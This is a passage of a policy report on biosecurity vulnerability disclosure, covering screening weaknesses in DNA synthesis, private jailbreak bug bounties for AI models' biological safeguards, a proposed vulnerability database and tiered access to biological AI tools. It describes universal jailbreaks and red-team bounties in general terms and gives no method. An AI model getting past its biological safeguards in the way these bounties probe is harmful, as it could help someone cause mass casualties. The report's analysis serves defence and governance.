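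Wheeler, Carter and colleagues (2024) warn in *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that a carefully curated database of dangerous sequences could point a malicious person towards ways to cause harm. They thought the first database for IBBIS's screening tool posed little risk of this because it drew only on sequences that public databases already listed as hazardous. A database with less familiar sequences might need more protection.

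SBRC members have taken part in at least two coordinated responses to possible weaknesses, the Paraphrase Project and a later study led by Ben-Gurion University in Israel. The consortium has drawn up agreements, based on normal cybersecurity practice, for sharing sensitive findings during a response. It is now trying to set up a standing group to connect the people who test screening tools with the people who maintain them. Someone who found a weakness could then go to that group. Horvitz and Wittmann had to assemble a team through their own contacts, and few researchers could expect to reach a synthesis company's chief executive directly.

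The consortium's funding is small and uncertain. In a 2026 appeal for donations, the SBRC said it had enough money to last until the end of the year and asked for between $162,500 and $539,800 to cover 2027. Even the larger sum is less than 1% of the value of the US government's contract for CVE. The SBRC handles far fewer weaknesses than CVE, but a company that relies on it for private warnings needs to know it will still exist next year.

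### Invitation-only bounties

AI companies also use private reporting for the biological safeguards on their general-purpose models. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, meaning single methods that reliably get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Both have limited their biology bounties to people they have invited or approved.

OpenAI has run a series of these bounties since July 2025. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten test questions with one method, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several methods. The company offered $25,000 again for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, this time with five questions. In July OpenAI (2026) made the bounty an ongoing private programme, beginning with GPT-5.6, and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

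Applicants to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted must sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement covers all prompts, model responses, findings and communications.

*OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an exceptional critical finding about an ordinary security flaw can now earn more than three times OpenAI's top biology reward. The two rewards aren't directly comparable, since a serious security flaw might let an attacker steal data or take control of a system. But Millett's point about poorly funded toolmakers hardly applies to a company of OpenAI's size, which could presumably pay more for biology if it wanted more people to look for weaknesses there.

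Anthropic works with HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties for other organisations. In May 2025, Anthropic offered researchers up to $25,000 to test a safeguard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse before its release, according to Plushcap's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Anthropic has since started a continuing programme, partly to give people a single legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already circulating in public, as its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* explains.

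These bounties avoid most of the dangers on Millett's list. The company consents to the tests, both sides know the reward in advance, and nobody has to make anything in a laboratory. The secrecy is a more serious problem, because participants can't warn other developers whose models may have the same weakness. OpenAI could warn them, though the bounty terms don't require it to. The company also chooses the test questions and judges whether an attempt has succeeded, so the public learns only the results the company decides to release.

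### What secrecy can hide

People who favour openness say a synthesis company or AI developer could neglect private reports, as software companies once did. Its customers and regulators would have no way to know, and it might believe its safeguards were adequate.

The Paraphrase Project is only limited evidence against this, because everyone involved wanted to fix the problem. Diggans said his first response was "gratitude and excitement". We can't tell from the project how a company would behave if the repair were expensive, or if it thought the finder was exaggerating.

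Private reporting can also miss people who need to know. The gene synthesis consortium's members heard about the weakness in about July 2024, but not every synthesis company belongs to the consortium. A company outside it that used its own screening software may not have heard until the preliminary paper appeared that December, more than a year after the discovery. Full publication in 2023 would have reached such a company sooner, but it would also have reached everyone else while many tools still had the weakness.

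The results are also hard to check. The evidence that the fixes work and the evidence from the 2026 test both come mostly from a team that includes developers of the screening tools. IBBIS holds the sensitive data from the 2026 test, and readers who don't apply to see it have to trust the authors. Allowing outside scientists to apply is better than total secrecy, but they have to accept non-disclosure terms that may restrict what they can say if they find a mistake.

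Supporters of restriction can reply that it is possible to warn people without giving them instructions. Some years before the Paraphrase Project, another team used AI to design thousands of molecules that were probably as toxic as nerve agents. It published a warning about the work but withheld the structures. A finder could similarly announce that a screening weakness exists, and that certain companies have or haven't fixed it, without explaining how to exploit it. This would restore some of the pressure that publication puts on software companies. But outsiders still couldn't judge how serious the weakness was, and for some weaknesses even a short announcement might reveal too much.

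The number of people who would misuse the details also matters. Diggans said that Twist had referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years, and that the number of people trying to misuse synthetic DNA "may be very close to zero". The referral count can't include orders that screening missed, but if he is roughly right, publishing a weakness is less likely to help an attacker than it would be in software, where attackers are common. Supporters of secrecy can still argue that even one attacker is too many, because the result could be a pandemic.

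The scarcity of attackers also makes outside testing more important. Software companies learn about many of their flaws when somebody exploits them. A synthesis company may go years without a serious attempt to get past its screening, and during that time a weak system will look the same as a strong one. Casadevall praised the Paraphrase Project for correcting known vulnerabilities but also asked which ones are still unknown. Few people can look for them if only a small group may see what earlier researchers found.

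## How a vulnerability database for biology and AI could be built

The managers of a vulnerability database can decide separately who may submit a report, who hears about a weakness before there is a fix, and what the public eventually gets to read, so they don't have to publish everything or nothing. This splits much of the dispute over secrecy into smaller choices, some of them fairly easy.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have built such a database for biology or published a detailed plan for one. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, write that biology has "no settled protocol" for handling a concern that an AI model reveals. Parts of a system exist. The SBRC coordinates private warnings among makers of screening tools, IBBIS controls access to the Paraphrase Project's data, and the largest AI companies exchange information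 about attacks on their models. Other parts are only proposals. Khan and Thorat (2026), in *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*, want synthesis companies to share test findings the way computer emergency response teams coordinate software disclosures. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) sets out to categorise the vulnerabilities of AI agents that do biological research. Categories would help with sorting a database's records, but someone would still have to collect the reports and get them to people who can act on them.

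### What to record and what to leave out

Some faults in screening software are ordinary programming errors, which the developer can patch and CVE can already record. Others come from an outdated list of hazards, which the developer can update, though the next biological discovery may make it outdated again. Still others come from the screening method itself. Chan and colleagues trace several known weaknesses to the tools' reliance on similarity to known hazards. Developers can reduce that problem, but no single update will remove it.

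A weakness in a hosted AI model's safeguards can be fixed, but the database should mark one in an open-weight model as permanent in existing copies. The record would still help companies that host the model for others and developers about to release a similar one.

Weaknesses in access checks are usually the easiest to fix, because a host can change its procedures without new science. Millett suggests that a reporting process could cover checks on customers as well as on what they order.

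No maintainer can patch a weakness in biology itself, such as a virus variant that existing vaccines protect against poorly, and new vaccines may take years. Until they are ready, a central record of such weaknesses would help an attacker more than anyone else, so the database should leave them out, along with any instructions for making or altering a pathogen. Vaccine developers and public health agencies may still need to know, and whoever finds the weakness can tell them directly.

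The boundary is awkward when a biological discovery makes a screening tool outdated. The database can record the tool's failure without describing the discovery, for example by stating that hazard list 12 is incomplete and that users should install list 13. This still reveals some information, because anyone who has both lists can compare them, as attackers do with software updates. Encrypting the distributed lists would make the comparison harder.

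Staff could use the SBRC's shared list to decide what counts as a failure, but only for sequences its members have already classified. Harder cases would remain, such as Millett's example of a gene whose product becomes hazardous only after heavy chemical modification.

### The life of a report

Suppose a scientist registers for a hosted protein-design model with a university email address and later changes jobs. Two years later, the scientist notices that the host's user check still accepts the old address, which has expired. Email checks are common. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), written after workshops with synthesis companies and other experts, includes automated email verification among the reasonable ways to confirm a customer's identity.

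The scientist first sends the database a short message that names the host and the type of problem but leaves out the details. A staff member replies with a secure way to send the rest. The staff then check whether anyone has reported the problem before. They also check whether the account is plausible, since AI has made convincing false reports easy to produce.

They then ask the host for permission to test. A cooperating university creates an email address and closes it, and a tester tries to register with the closed address. The test ends as soon as the host accepts the address, so nobody has to query the model.

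Confirming a weakness in screening is harder. Millett advises testers to take as few steps as possible towards a real hazard. Khan and Thorat recommend harmless substitutes and simulated systems, with legal and ethical review. They admit, though, that a test mild enough to be safe may miss a serious problem. Experts disagree on how much testing is safe. The database would probably have to list some weaknesses as plausible but unconfirmed.

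In the email case, the tester learns that the host bought its check from an outside supplier. Two other model hosts and a synthesis company use the same check. The staff warn all of them on the same day. The supplier changes the check so that it uses the university's own sign-in system to confirm that an account is still active. Its customers also have to recheck their existing users, because the new check applies only to new registrations.

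A software researcher who finds a flaw normally gives the supplier a deadline and then publishes. Trump and colleagues suggest that when a developer holds back a new biological model so that defenders can prepare, the delay should end once specified work is complete, such as an audit or an update to screening, rather than on a fixed date. Their reason is that assessing a model's biological risks may take weeks or months. A vulnerability database could use the same rule, but a company could then prevent publication by never finishing the work.

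One compromise is to set deadlines for the supplier's progress but no fixed publication date. The supplier might have 14 days to reply and 60 days to propose a fix. If it missed either deadline, the staff would privately tell its customers, who could stop using the product. This would put commercial pressure on the supplier without informing attackers, although it would work only if the customers care.

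After the fix, someone independent of the supplier repeats the original test and also tries valid addresses, in case the new check locks out legitimate scientists. Screening companies already have part of what they need for this step. In January 2025 the EBRC reported that they had no way to measure how well their screening worked, but members of the SBRC can now use automatically generated test sets to see whether their systems meet its current standard. Regulators are using the same sets to develop their own assessments.

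The last decision is what to publish. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) sets out a process for making this decision about research at RAND, a US research institute. Researchers answer a few questions before a project starts, usually in less than half an hour, and a longer set once it is under way. They repeat both sets at the end, because the work may have produced unexpected hazards. An independent group reviews the answers where necessary. The operators of a vulnerability database could review each record in the same way, once when the report arrives and again after the fix.

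The answer may be to publish only part of a finding. Khan and Thorat cite a study of BLAST, a widely used program for comparing sequences. On average, 34% of BLAST's results wrongly flagged a similarity to a sequence of concern. The researchers published that figure but withheld the cases in which BLAST missed a hazard.

### Two versions of one record

Once everyone has fixed the email check, the public and restricted entries might look like this:

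| Field | Public entry | Restricted entry |
|---|---|---|
| Number | BV-17 | BV-17 |
| Type | Access check | Access check |
| Description | An email check accepted some expired university addresses | The same, with the steps for repeating the test |
| Affected | The supplier's product, versions 1 to 3 | The four organisations that used it |
| Fix | Install version 4 and recheck existing users | The date on which each organisation did both |
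| Retest | Passed, with the date | The test results and the tester's name |
| Severity | Low | Each rating, with the reasons for it |
| Finder | Named if the finder agrees | Name and contact details |
| Next review | Date | Date, and a log of who has read the entry |

Until a vulnerability is fixed, its public entry would contain only its number, its type and the date of the report. Outsiders could still count the open reports and see how old they were, so they could tell if vulnerabilities were generally going unfixed, but not which company was responsible.

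Very little in this restricted entry is dangerous, and most of it could become public within a few months. For a weakness in screening, the description and test results might have to stay restricted for years.

### Where software severity scores fail

The email weakness would score 5.3 on CVSS, the 0-to-10 severity scale for software vulnerabilities, if raters treated it as a small loss of confidentiality. The score would be the same whether the model behind the check predicted how well an enzyme survives heat or could help someone redesign a dangerous virus. A host that considers confidentiality especially important can adjust the score, but this raises it only to 6.1.

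CVSS also scores a weakness one product at a time, but biological safeguards often share weaknesses. Suppose a model's host and a synthesis company each turn away 90% of illegitimate applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of those applicants get past both. If both rely on the same email check and make exactly the same mistakes, 10% get past both and the second safeguard adds nothing, but each product's score is the same in both cases.

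The main CVSS ratings only go up to the total loss of a computer system, which its owner can often restore from a backup. They have no level for deaths from an outbreak, which are irreversible.

The lack of a fix hardly affects a CVSS score. In biology it makes a large difference, because a weakness with no fix is both more urgent for the people who have to find some other protection and more dangerous to publish. A single number can't distinguish between these two effects.

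The need for laboratory skill, on the other hand, can make a biological weakness less serious than it looks. Someone who gets past a safeguard may still face months of difficult work, whereas a software attack often runs by itself once written. How much a rating should allow for this is uncertain and will change. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a report for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, discusses the randomised trial in which AI gave 153 novices no clear overall benefit in the laboratory. Participants with AI still did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks. Its authors, whose organisation helped to pay for the trial, would bet that later trials will find a benefit. Any rating for skill therefore needs to be dated and kept up to date.

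Atanda and colleagues offer a possible replacement, although they designed it for research findings. They rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, on scales adapted from those of US intelligence agencies, and use the two ratings to place a project on a five-by-five grid. The grid has four risk groups, from "no risk" to "critical", each with recommended actions. A low-risk project can go ahead without restrictions, researchers on a higher-risk project may have to withhold some of their methods or data, and in rare cases the project stops.

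The grid is quick to use and can take account of a pandemic. But known cases of misuse are so rare that the likelihood ratings would be mostly guesswork. Some users of such grids multiply the two ratings, but a database shouldn't. An almost certain nuisance (5 × 1) and an unlikely catastrophe (1 × 5) would both score 5, though they call for very different responses.

Another option is for the record to give no total, only separate ratings for the worst plausible harm, the number of safeguards affected, the skill an attacker needs and the progress of the fix. For the email weakness, these might be low harm, four organisations, no special skill and fixed. A long list is harder to sort by four ratings than by one, and raters may disagree about each. That would matter less in biology for now, because there are few enough reports for staff to read them all. This could change if AI starts to find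 biological weaknesses as quickly as it finds software flaws. Trump and colleagues report that about 50 Anthropic partners used one of the company's models to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws.

Separate ratings seem better while the numbers are small. The ratings should stay restricted until there is a fix, since an attacker would learn where to look from a public label of "critical, unfixed".

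### The database as a target

A collection of unfixed weaknesses from many organisations would be more valuable to a thief than any one company's files. Attackers have stolen such files before. In 2015 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced that an attacker had broken into a privileged user's account and read restricted reports about Firefox vulnerabilities. Mozilla believed that the attacker had used one of those vulnerabilities against Firefox users.

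Participants in the EBRC's workshops disagreed about how to balance security and accessibility for a related kind of database, the lists of sequences of concern that screening tools use. The EBRC concluded that a database's protection should depend on its contents and intended users. It recommended stronger security for databases with unencrypted sequences from new threats or from organisms that the law doesn't yet control. A vulnerability database could follow the same principle and protect the email record much less than a record of a screening failure.

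Records that are harmless individually may also be dangerous together. For example, one record might show that a certain company hasn't installed an update. A few hundred records like that would show which companies had the weakest checks.

Experts already disagree about whether to publish a much simpler list, of synthesis companies that screen. The EBRC called a public list of companies that say they follow the US screening framework "critical", because researchers with federal funding needed to know where they could buy. The IFP report argues against listing companies that screen, since this would show a malicious buyer which ones to avoid. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars. Thefts fell sharply in American cities that adopted LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which cars they were.

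The comparison isn't perfect, since members of the gene synthesis consortium already say publicly that they screen. The argument for hiding the names would weaken if governments made screening compulsory. But the argument applies more strongly to a vulnerability database, which would identify particular failures as well as particular companies. The public part could give totals, such as "18 of 20 known users have installed the fix", and leave out the names. Customers then couldn't avoid a negligent company, and the company would feel less pressure. Naming a company that has ignored repeated private warnings may be worth the risk for something like the email check, but it would be much harder to justify if the weakness could lead someone to dangerous DNA.

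Managers can reduce the damage from a theft by keeping descriptions of weaknesses in one system and the names of affected organisations in another, with different administrators, so that a thief would have to break into both. Splitting the records this way slows urgent work. The protection is also limited, because a maintainer who is fixing a problem needs both parts, and a thief could steal them from the maintainer's computer.

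A database can also store a pointer in place of the details. The record would show that a test file exists and who holds it, but would contain none of the file. The holder might be the toolmaker or a custodian such as IBBIS. Pointers could help with work that has no public record. The IFP report mentions three studies of synthesis screening that remain unpublished, partly to avoid revealing specific vulnerabilities. A pointer would let approved researchers learn that such a study exists and ask to see it. The drawback is that the holder might lose the file, close down or refuse every request. Anyone who stole a pointer would also learn who holds the file. Even so, pointers seem the safest choice for sequences and prompts that would directly help an attacker.

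None of this stops an insider who has permission to read the records. Logging every view can expose someone who reads far more than the job requires, and it may deter others. But logging usually reveals misuse after the damage is done, so managers should also give each maintainer only the records about their own products and require two people to approve any large download.

Expiry dates can limit how long a person has access, so that a maintainer who has finished a repair can no longer open the record. They can also set a date by which the staff must publish the details, delete them or explain why they should stay restricted. Deletion is safe for the email weakness, because anyone could write the test again in an afternoon. For screening, the staff may need the old test to check that a later update hasn't brought the weakness back. Expiry dates don't affect copies that people have already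 made.

### Organisations that already share warnings

Companies in many industries warn each other about security threats through information sharing and analysis centres. The one for biology is the Bioeconomy Information Sharing and Analysis Center (BIO-ISAC), a US nonprofit founded in 2021. Its services include confidential information sharing and coordinated vulnerability disclosure, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Cybersecurity and Food Defense*.

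BIO-ISAC concentrates on cybersecurity, so it could handle the email weakness or a flaw in laboratory equipment with little change, but it would need more biologists to judge a failure in sequence screening. It is also small, with no more than 50 employees, according to MTEC's *Bioeconomy Information Sharing and Analysis Center*, a directory page from a US medical technology consortium. The magazine article argues that BIO-ISAC should also help to build a network for monitoring disease across people, animals and food.

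For general-purpose models, the closest thing to a shared database is an agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. In testimony to Congress, Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, named the six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats from people trying to break into or manipulate models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons.

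In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had set up legal arrangements to protect trade secrets and keep the exchange within competition law, which can discourage rivals from sharing information. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use biological prompts. The update gives no figures for how many weaknesses the members shared or fixed, so outsiders can't judge how well the arrangement works.

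The agreement is voluntary and applies only between member companies. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI companies, and to build channels to governments. Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls for clearer legal protection for those who share. Khan and Thorat note that synthesis companies also risk damaging their reputation if they admit a weakness, and may lose customers who think the company will pass on their unpublished sequences. A database could reduce the second risk by refusing to accept customer orders as evidence.

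Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* also separates information sharing from incident reporting. It describes an incident report as something a company typically sends to an authority, within a set time, after something has gone wrong. If someone had used an expired address to obtain a dangerous design, the host would need to send an incident report as well as report the weakness to the database.

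The SBRC is the obvious body to handle weaknesses in sequence screening. The Forum is already a member, and IBBIS, which hosts the SBRC, lists vulnerability disclosure among its areas of work.

These bodies could start with a shared report form and numbering system. Each would keep its own restricted records, and a small public index would list each entry's number, type and date. This would be cheaper than a new central database and would leave less to steal in any one place. But it would not cover the many biological AI tools that come from university laboratories outside these bodies. Someone who found a weakness in one of those tools would probably still have to email the scientists who made it, with no guarantee of a reply.

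## The case for matching access to a model's risk

A university laboratory that builds a biological AI tool usually decides for itself how widely to release it, and until recently had little guidance. In January 2026, Carter and Butchello tried to provide some in a framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). They argue that many tools need no restrictions.

The framework has two principles. The first is that access should depend on the tool's risk and on how much of the tool the user gets. The second is that hosts should balance security against fair access, so that a scientist with a good reason to use a tool can get it wherever they work. These principles can conflict, because people at famous universities find it easiest to prove that they are scientists. Carter and Butchello think API access helps with both, since it allows oversight while reaching more users.

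In 2024 NTI described managed access as a range of options between fully open and fully closed software. For the new framework, Carter and Butchello first interviewed people from six projects that had restricted a biological resource or thought about doing so. They then interviewed 15 more people, circulated a draft and held an online workshop in September 2025. The framework is a good guide to what practitioners consider workable, but nobody has tested whether its checks prevent misuse. The participants named in the report all belong to organisations based in North America or Europe, even though the framework promises fair access to scientists elsewhere.

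### Four levels and two kinds of access

The framework sorts tools into four risk levels and sets out who should get each one, either as a complete download or through an API:

| Risk level | Who may download the code, data and weights | Who may use the API |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | People with a confirmed identity and a suitable affiliation | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | People who also have a reason to use the tool | People with a confirmed identity and a suitable affiliation |
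| 4 (high) | People who also have a specific project that needs the tool | People with a confirmed identity, a suitable affiliation and a reason to use the tool |

For tools above level 1, API users go through the checks that the framework sets for downloading a tool one level lower. These checks are lighter than those for downloading the same tool because the host can still act after granting access, for example by monitoring requests and verifying heavy users again. Some APIs let users fine-tune a model on their own data, and the host can monitor that too.

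Carter and Butchello don't show that hosting a model justifies loosening access controls by exactly one level, and probably no one could at present. They allow the looser controls only "with appropriate oversight", and they admit that many of the monitoring methods are underdeveloped. A host that never looks at its logs would be relaxing its checks without the oversight meant to justify it.

Anyone may use the API at Level 2, but a host can't easily spot one person's unusual behaviour if it doesn't know which requests come from the same person. A few interviewees favoured combining an API with basic user checks, partly to keep out chatbots and other automated users. Such checks seem sensible even where the grid doesn't require them.

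### How a tool gets its level

A developer begins by considering how much the tool could help someone cause harm. Carter and Butchello list possible kinds of misuse for eight categories of tool, from protein design to software that plans and runs experiments. They adapted the list from the Global Risk Index, published in September 2025 by the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The danger also depends on who might want to misuse the tool and what else they would need, so biosecurity experts would ideally help with the assessment, but most developers don't know any.

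Three other features can raise the level:

- **New experimental data.** Pathogen data are scarce, so a model that learns from measurements nobody else has may be able to do things that other models can't. The concern is greater if the developer keeps running new experiments to improve the model.
- **Novel designs.** The model can design working molecules that differ greatly from anything in nature, especially if laboratory tests have confirmed that they work.
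- **Generality.** The model makes useful predictions or designs across many kinds of organism.

The framework gives an example for each level. A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules is at level 1. Level 2 includes a large model trained broadly on protein or genome sequences, if nobody has tested its results in a laboratory.

The level 3 example is a model that designs variants of adeno-associated virus, which gene therapies often use to carry DNA into a patient's cells. The treatment may not work for patients who are already immune to the natural virus, so the model searches for variants that their immune systems won't block. The same ability would be alarming in a model of a dangerous virus, but this model probably wouldn't work on other viruses. The level 4 example is a model that learns from the genomes of high-risk pathogens and that its developers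 have checked against new experiments on what different variants do.

These examples suggest that a model's purpose matters more than its generality, since the broad model at level 2 ranks below the narrow gene-therapy model. But the framework has no rule for weighting the features, so two careful laboratories could put the same tool at different levels. A laboratory that grades its own work also has a reason to choose level 1, which requires no further effort.

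A tool's level can also change after its release. Evo 2, a genome model, resembles the level 2 example in its breadth. But researchers have since used it to make working bacterial viruses, and under the framework, this kind of laboratory confirmation is grounds for a higher level. Raising Evo 2's level now would affect only its successors, because anyone can already download the weights.

Carter and Butchello accept that the levels depend on judgement. Many of the people in their case studies had assessed risk ad hoc, with little guidance, so even a rough common method would be an improvement. They expect developers to revise the levels with experience and want funders to pay for public scoring guides vetted by biosecurity experts. They also recommend assessing a tool before training it, so that a team expecting to reach level 3 or 4 can budget for an API from the start instead of building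 one in a hurry when the model is finished.

### What the host checks

For a level 2 download, the host confirms an email address or phone number automatically and checks that the person belongs to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in biological AI. An institutional email address is the simplest evidence, but membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation is also enough. If the host doesn't recognize the institution, it looks for a website or other public information.

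For a level 3 download, the host needs to be more certain of the applicant's identity, so it might hold a video call or check a government identity document. The host also looks for signs that the applicant is part of the scientific community, such as publications, a conference talk or an employer that does relevant work. If a training course on preventing misuse is available, the applicant should have completed it.

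At level 4, anyone who wants to download the model must also have a specific project. The host can ask for grant documents or evidence that the applicant's institution supports or oversees the work, or speak to a colleague who knows the plans.

Carter and Butchello based these checks on the practices of DNA synthesis companies. Even the level 4 checks are lighter than the companies' checks on their riskiest orders, because the user of a model gets only information and still has to make the molecule. Tools that control laboratory robots may therefore need more oversight than the grid provides.

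None of these checks can establish what a person intends to do. A scientist with a real job and a plausible project would pass at every level. Chan and colleagues treat insiders as a distinct risk because insiders can get around verification and monitoring. The checks are more likely to stop someone who has no connection to science and can't convincingly fake one.

### A student asks for the gene-therapy model

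A doctoral student at a small institute wants to use the level 3 model that designs gene-therapy vectors. The host has never heard of the institute, whose staff use ordinary commercial email addresses, and the student hasn't published anything yet.

The student first applies for API access. An automated check confirms that the email address works but can't connect it to the institute. A fully automated system might reject the application, which is why one of the framework's interviewees wanted a person to review such cases. A member of the host's staff finds the institute's website, which lists the student's research group, and the student explains why the address looks unofficial. That is enough to get access. The student doesn't have to give a reason for using the model, because the host will be able to see how they use it. If the requests later have nothing to do with gene therapy, the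 host can ask about them or close the account.

Some months later the student asks to download the model to fine-tune it on measurements from the laboratory's own patients, which the laboratory can't send to an outside computer. This time the host needs a reason, and this is a good one. Wanting to repeat a published result would also be a good reason, since Carter and Butchello want hosts to accept peer review and reproducibility as grounds for access whenever possible.

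The host also has to confirm the student's identity more firmly, so it arranges a video call. The student may still qualify without publications. A conference poster or evidence that the institute does medical research would help, and the framework allows for a reasonable explanation if the usual evidence isn't enough. The student then signs a licence that forbids passing the model on, after which the host can no longer see how the student uses it. For a level 4 model, the host would also have asked for the grant documents or called the student's supervisor.

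A student at a well-known university would probably have got API access within minutes through an automatic check of their email address, whereas this student could get it only because someone spent time on the application. Carter and Butchello recognise that measures of legitimacy often favour rich, established institutions, particularly over those in the Global South. They propose flexible criteria, but these take staff time to apply and make it easier for a dishonest applicant to invent a story.

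### How many tools this would affect

The Global Risk Index, described in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), gives some idea of how many tools might need restrictions. Its makers defined eight categories of tool, found more than 1,100 examples from 76 countries and selected 57 leading ones for detailed assessment. They scored each of the 57 on how much its capabilities could contribute to misuse and on how mature and available it was, then combined the scores.

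In RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, assessors rated 13 of 57 tools (23%) "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they should be reviewed case by case. The other 29, about half, needed no immediate action. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 61.5% of the Red tools were fully open source.

The assessors chose the 57 tools because they were state of the art, so the Index doesn't show that a quarter of all biological AI tools are dangerous. Availability also counts towards the combined score, so an open tool would probably score higher than the same tool behind an API. This makes it not very surprising that most of the Red tools are open.

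Chan and colleagues report from the Index that capability for misuse did not correlate with accessibility across the 57 tools, and that 82.5% of the tools had at least one open-source component. If developers had been holding back their riskier tools, the tools more capable of misuse should have been harder to get. Apparently they weren't, which supports Carter and Butchello's view that developers need guidance.

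A developer placing a tool in the NTI grid should use only the Index's assessment of capability, because the combined score already depends on the tool's availability, which is what the developer is trying to decide.

However, a laboratory can't look up its own model in the Index. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the Index's makers didn't name the tools they assessed, presumably to avoid directing malicious readers to them. The makers did report results by category, and protein engineering had the most tools in need of immediate action.

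RAND is now developing an observatory to keep the assessments up to date. Its public website will carry summaries, and only trusted government users will see the details. RAND also plans a calculator for developers, who will enter a model's characteristics and their release plans, and get an estimate of the risk and suggested safeguards. This could make self-assessment more consistent, though RAND stresses that the result won't be a safety certificate. Managed access also features in RAND's wider advice. In August 2026, Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reported that protecting biological tools and datasets was one of nine measures RAND had proposed against AI-enabled biological attacks.

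### Platforms that could do the checking

Many laboratories couldn't run the checks themselves. Even simple registration at level 2 needs someone to maintain it, which is hard for a research group whose members leave every few years. Levels 3 and 4 need people to assess applications for as long as the tool is in use. In Carter and Butchello's case studies, people at US national laboratories were confident they had the computers, lawyers and staff for managed access, while smaller organisations worried about hosting costs and legal fees.

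Academic careers also reward openness. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees, praises the framework but doubts that university laboratories will adopt it. It took years to persuade such committees to value open-source software, and most still wouldn't count a managed release as a contribution. A scientist who restricts a model could therefore pay to host it for years and get less credit than a colleague who posted the weights online. This objection is serious because, according to the commentary, academic laboratories do most of the latest model development.

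Carter and Butchello's main solution is for shared platforms to host the tools and check the users. They want funders to pay for new platforms where necessary, and to offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly. A platform could also show developers how many people use their tools. Those numbers might eventually help developers get promoted, if promotion committees agree to consider them.

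Parts of a managed access system already exist. Several interviewees mentioned Galaxy, a hub that lets biologists run analysis software through a simple interface, as an example of how hosting can widen access. Hugging Face, a site that distributes AI models of all kinds, lets developers require users to register and accept a licence before downloading a model. Companies such as Neurosnap and Tamarind Bio offer biological AI tools through easy-to-use websites. They set up these services for commercial reasons, but some of their access controls may also serve biosecurity.

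The best kind of platform probably depends on the tool's risk. For riskier tools, Carter and Butchello suggest platforms built around an existing community, such as the scientists a particular funder supports, because the people running the platform already know the users and their projects. Lower-risk tools have many more users, who often want to compare several similar tools, so a large general platform makes more sense.

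Platforms would be expensive to build and maintain, and they could put off legitimate users who didn't trust whoever ran them. Some foreign scientists might find it hard to take part in a platform run by a US government laboratory. One interviewee said that some researchers might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

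### First attempts at tiered access

The most ambitious plan comes from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccine development. Its Pandemic Preparedness Engine is meant to combine data and AI tools for every stage of making a vaccine, from tracking a new pathogen to preparing documents for regulators. AI agents would carry out many of the steps.

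Carter and Olsen explain in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine* that users will need to pass stricter checks to reach the riskier data and tools. The same system will protect patients' genetic and clinical data, companies' designs and anything else that comes with legal conditions. Using one system for both purposes should save effort, because people who need full access will be signing contracts with CEPI anyway, and those contracts can include biosecurity terms. It could also make refusals harder to understand, since applicants may not know whether they were refused to contain a dangerous capability or to protect a trade secret.

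Besides checking users, CEPI plans a federated system, in which data can stay with the organisations that hold them, and an AI agent that looks for signs of misuse. It is also working with RAND to identify ways someone might misuse the Engine.

Fair access to the Engine is particularly important because the next outbreak may begin in a country whose scientists need it immediately but have few of the usual credentials. CEPI therefore wants to settle clear access criteria in advance. In March 2026 it discussed this at a workshop in Nairobi with the World Health Organization's regional office for Africa. Participants wanted decisions about who counts as a trusted user to reflect local circumstances, and the people overseeing those decisions to be representative.

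Technical development of the Engine was "just beginning" when Carter and Olsen wrote, some time after that workshop. CEPI's strategy for 2027 to 2031 includes the biosecurity work, so evidence of how the tiers perform may be years away. CEPI's adoption of tiers would not be an entirely independent endorsement of the NTI framework, because Sarah Carter is the lead author of both documents and the philanthropic funder Sentinel Bio supports both projects.

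NTI wants to run its own demonstration. In about February 2026, Jaime Yassif wrote for NTI that the next steps were to define the risk tiers more clearly and then to develop a platform with partners to show how managed access could work in practice. It's unclear how far NTI had got by late 2026. A demonstration would be valuable even if it covered only a few tools because, unlike the interviews behind the framework, it could show how long the checks take, how many legitimate applicants fail them and how often reviewers disagree.

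### Copies that nobody can recall

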